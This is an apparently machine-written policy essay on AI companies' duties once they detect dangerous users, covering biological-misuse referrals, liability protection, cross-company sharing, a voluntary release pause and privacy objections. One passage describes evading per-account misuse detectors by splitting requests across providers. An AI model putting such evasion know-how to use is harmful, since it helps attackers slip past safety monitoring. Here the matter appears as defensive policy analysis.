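The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge will test what a company owes to strangers once its staff notice a dangerous user. If the plaintiffs win because OpenAI knew about the account, other companies may refer more users to the police, but they may become warier of creating records of what they knew. A ruling that OpenAI should have found the attacker's second account would put more pressure on companies to improve detection.

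In another suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco in November to stop them from developing more advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. A court order to stop development would limit future risks but would not help find dangerous users of existing models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can investigate without waiting for an attack. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that exaggerates how well it monitors misuse could face enforcement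 action. This encourages honest claims, though a company can also comply by making fewer claims.

### A protected channel for referrals

A company that finds a biologist's activity worrying needs somewhere suitable to send the case. Local police can respond to a threatened shooting, but few officers can tell whether an experiment on immune evasion makes sense for vaccine research. The state offices that receive AI incident reports weren't set up to judge virology either. A small federal team of biologists and investigators with access to intelligence about weapons programmes would be a better recipient.

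Quiet checks by specialists could make referrals worthwhile even if they stop far fewer attempts. In the earlier example, referring all eight real attempts and 210 innocent users to the police was worthwhile only if it stopped more than about a quarter of the attempts. If a specialist team instead spent two days quietly checking each case, at $100 an hour, and the loss of privacy did $500 of harm to each innocent user, the total cost would be about $450,000. Referrals would then be worthwhile if they stopped more than about 6% of the attempts.

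Legal protection would also make companies more willing to refer cases. Federal law already protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicious activity reports they file. A similar law could protect AI companies that make honest but mistaken referrals, provided that they send both sides of the conversation and explain their doubts. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but this doesn't protect companies from lawsuits.

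The law should give no protection to companies that knowingly make false reports or forward every flag without reading it. Otherwise, if reporting takes little effort and carries no risk, it could produce the flood of useless reports in the crying-wolf model. The protection also shouldn't excuse a company for ignoring a danger it had found.

The recipient should tell the company what happened to each case, even if only by marking it as serious, harmless or unresolved. The state laws offer very little feedback of this kind. They require the states to publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year, which a company can't use to find out whether its own reviewers were right. California must start in 2027, New York in 2028 (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*) and Illinois in 2029.

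Suppose a company makes 200 referrals in a year and gets verdicts on 150 of them, which find that 30 were serious. It would then know that about 20% of the resolved referrals were justified, and it would have 150 labelled examples for training reviewers and classifiers. Investigators would sometimes have to delay a verdict to protect a secret inquiry. The company would still need planted tests to estimate what it had missed.

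### Sharing between companies

A user can also get around a good detector by splitting requests among several companies' models. Suppose three companies each review an account after ten worrying questions, and someone sends four to each. None of them opens a review, although the person has asked twelve in total.

Companies already share some intelligence. Anthropic says it passed on information from the operations in its September threat report to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company. The Frontier Model Forum announced plans in 2026 to extend its information sharing beyond its members, according to Anthropic. The Forum also suggests that AI developers could share intelligence about misuse with DNA synthesis companies. For instance, a DNA supplier could look more closely at orders from someone an AI company had banned over a suspected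 weapons project.

The Forum is useful for describing new methods of misuse, which seldom requires naming anyone. If a suspected attacker is moving between services, it would be faster for the affected companies to contact each other directly. They could compare scrambled versions of email addresses and card numbers without exchanging full customer lists, but this wouldn't catch someone who used new details for each account.

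Antitrust law limits how closely companies can cooperate to prevent misuse. If competitors agreed to refuse the same customers, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott, and a shared list could also reveal who was buying from whom. It would be safer for each company to receive a warning, check its own evidence and make its own decision. A 2015 US cybersecurity law protected companies from antitrust claims and other lawsuits when they shared information about computer threats in approved ways. Congress could write a similar, narrow protection for companies that share information about biological misuse.

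Independent decisions would also protect users from other companies' mistakes. If one entry in ten were wrong, a list of 500 people banned over biology would include 50 innocent users. Automatic bans could shut them out of every leading model, perhaps without explanation. Each entry should therefore have an expiry date and a way to appeal. European privacy law adds limits, and the EU code recommends sharing agreements only if they include proportionate protection for sensitive information.

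### When companies give up revenue

Companies sometimes act before a law requires them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He said no incident had prompted the wider slowdown, which also included a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model.

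The pause is good evidence that a company may give up far more than its own losses alone would justify. If a new model would have earned $500 million a month, a three-month pause would cost $1.5 billion, enough to run the specialist team for 375 years at $4 million a year. Such decisions may be easier at Anthropic because a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of its board.

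Tying releases to better filters also changes incentives inside the company. Work on misuse detection usually costs money and brings in none, but during the pause, better filters let Anthropic sell a new model sooner. Managers may become impatient, though, and decide too early that the filters are good enough. A rushed team might reduce the false alarms that customers complain about by letting the filters miss more misuse. An outside tester could lower this risk by checking the filters before the pause ends.

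Competition may still weaken such commitments. While Anthropic holds back a model, customers can buy one from a competitor, and a competitor with weaker filters may gain the most. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks and let some customers avoid its 30-day storage rule after many businesses refused it. Competition may not have driven these changes, since both had other good reasons, including a more precise classifier and a planned replacement for the storage rule. But they show how quickly a company can revise a voluntary safeguard that customers dislike.

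One company's restraint also has limited effect on the industry. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate doesn't cover the release pause, but the pause would also have limited effect if other companies keep releasing similar models with weaker safeguards.

### Objections to new duties

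Critics expect heavy penalties to make companies overreact. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill on children's use of chatbots, would allow fines of up to $100,000 per violation, and civil liberties groups say the fines would lead companies to keep minors away from even basic AI tools, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots*. A fine for every unreported attacker could similarly make companies report innocent biologists or block their questions.

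As with banks, this objection is strong against penalties based only on missed cases, but weaker against a duty to run a competent search. An inspector could test recall and check how many referrals were unjustified, so that sending everything to the authorities would count as poor performance.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from a privacy group, would bar companies from giving police access to chats without a proper warrant. This would protect people who confide in a chatbot, but the police can't seek a warrant for a conversation they don't know exists. A company could send a short description and let a judge decide whether the police should see the full conversation. But specialists would find the description less useful than the conversation itself, and they might need to read many harmless conversations to find the ones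 that mattered.

A law could limit the intrusion by covering only severe biological misuse, requiring human review before a referral, and barring the recipient from using the material for unrelated investigations. But a government could later expand the list of reportable subjects, and these limits protect users only as long as courts and officials respect them.

Some users would respond to a new duty by moving to open-weight models. Suppose a provider catches 40% of attempts today and the duty would raise this to 60%. If a fifth of would-be attackers leave because of the duty, the provider catches 48 of every 100 original attempts, but if two-fifths leave, it catches only 36. The duty increases the number of attempts caught as long as fewer than a third of would-be attackers leave.

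People who left commercial models for open-weight ones would get less help only while the open-weight models remained weaker. As open-weight models improve, checks by DNA suppliers and other sellers of laboratory materials will matter more.
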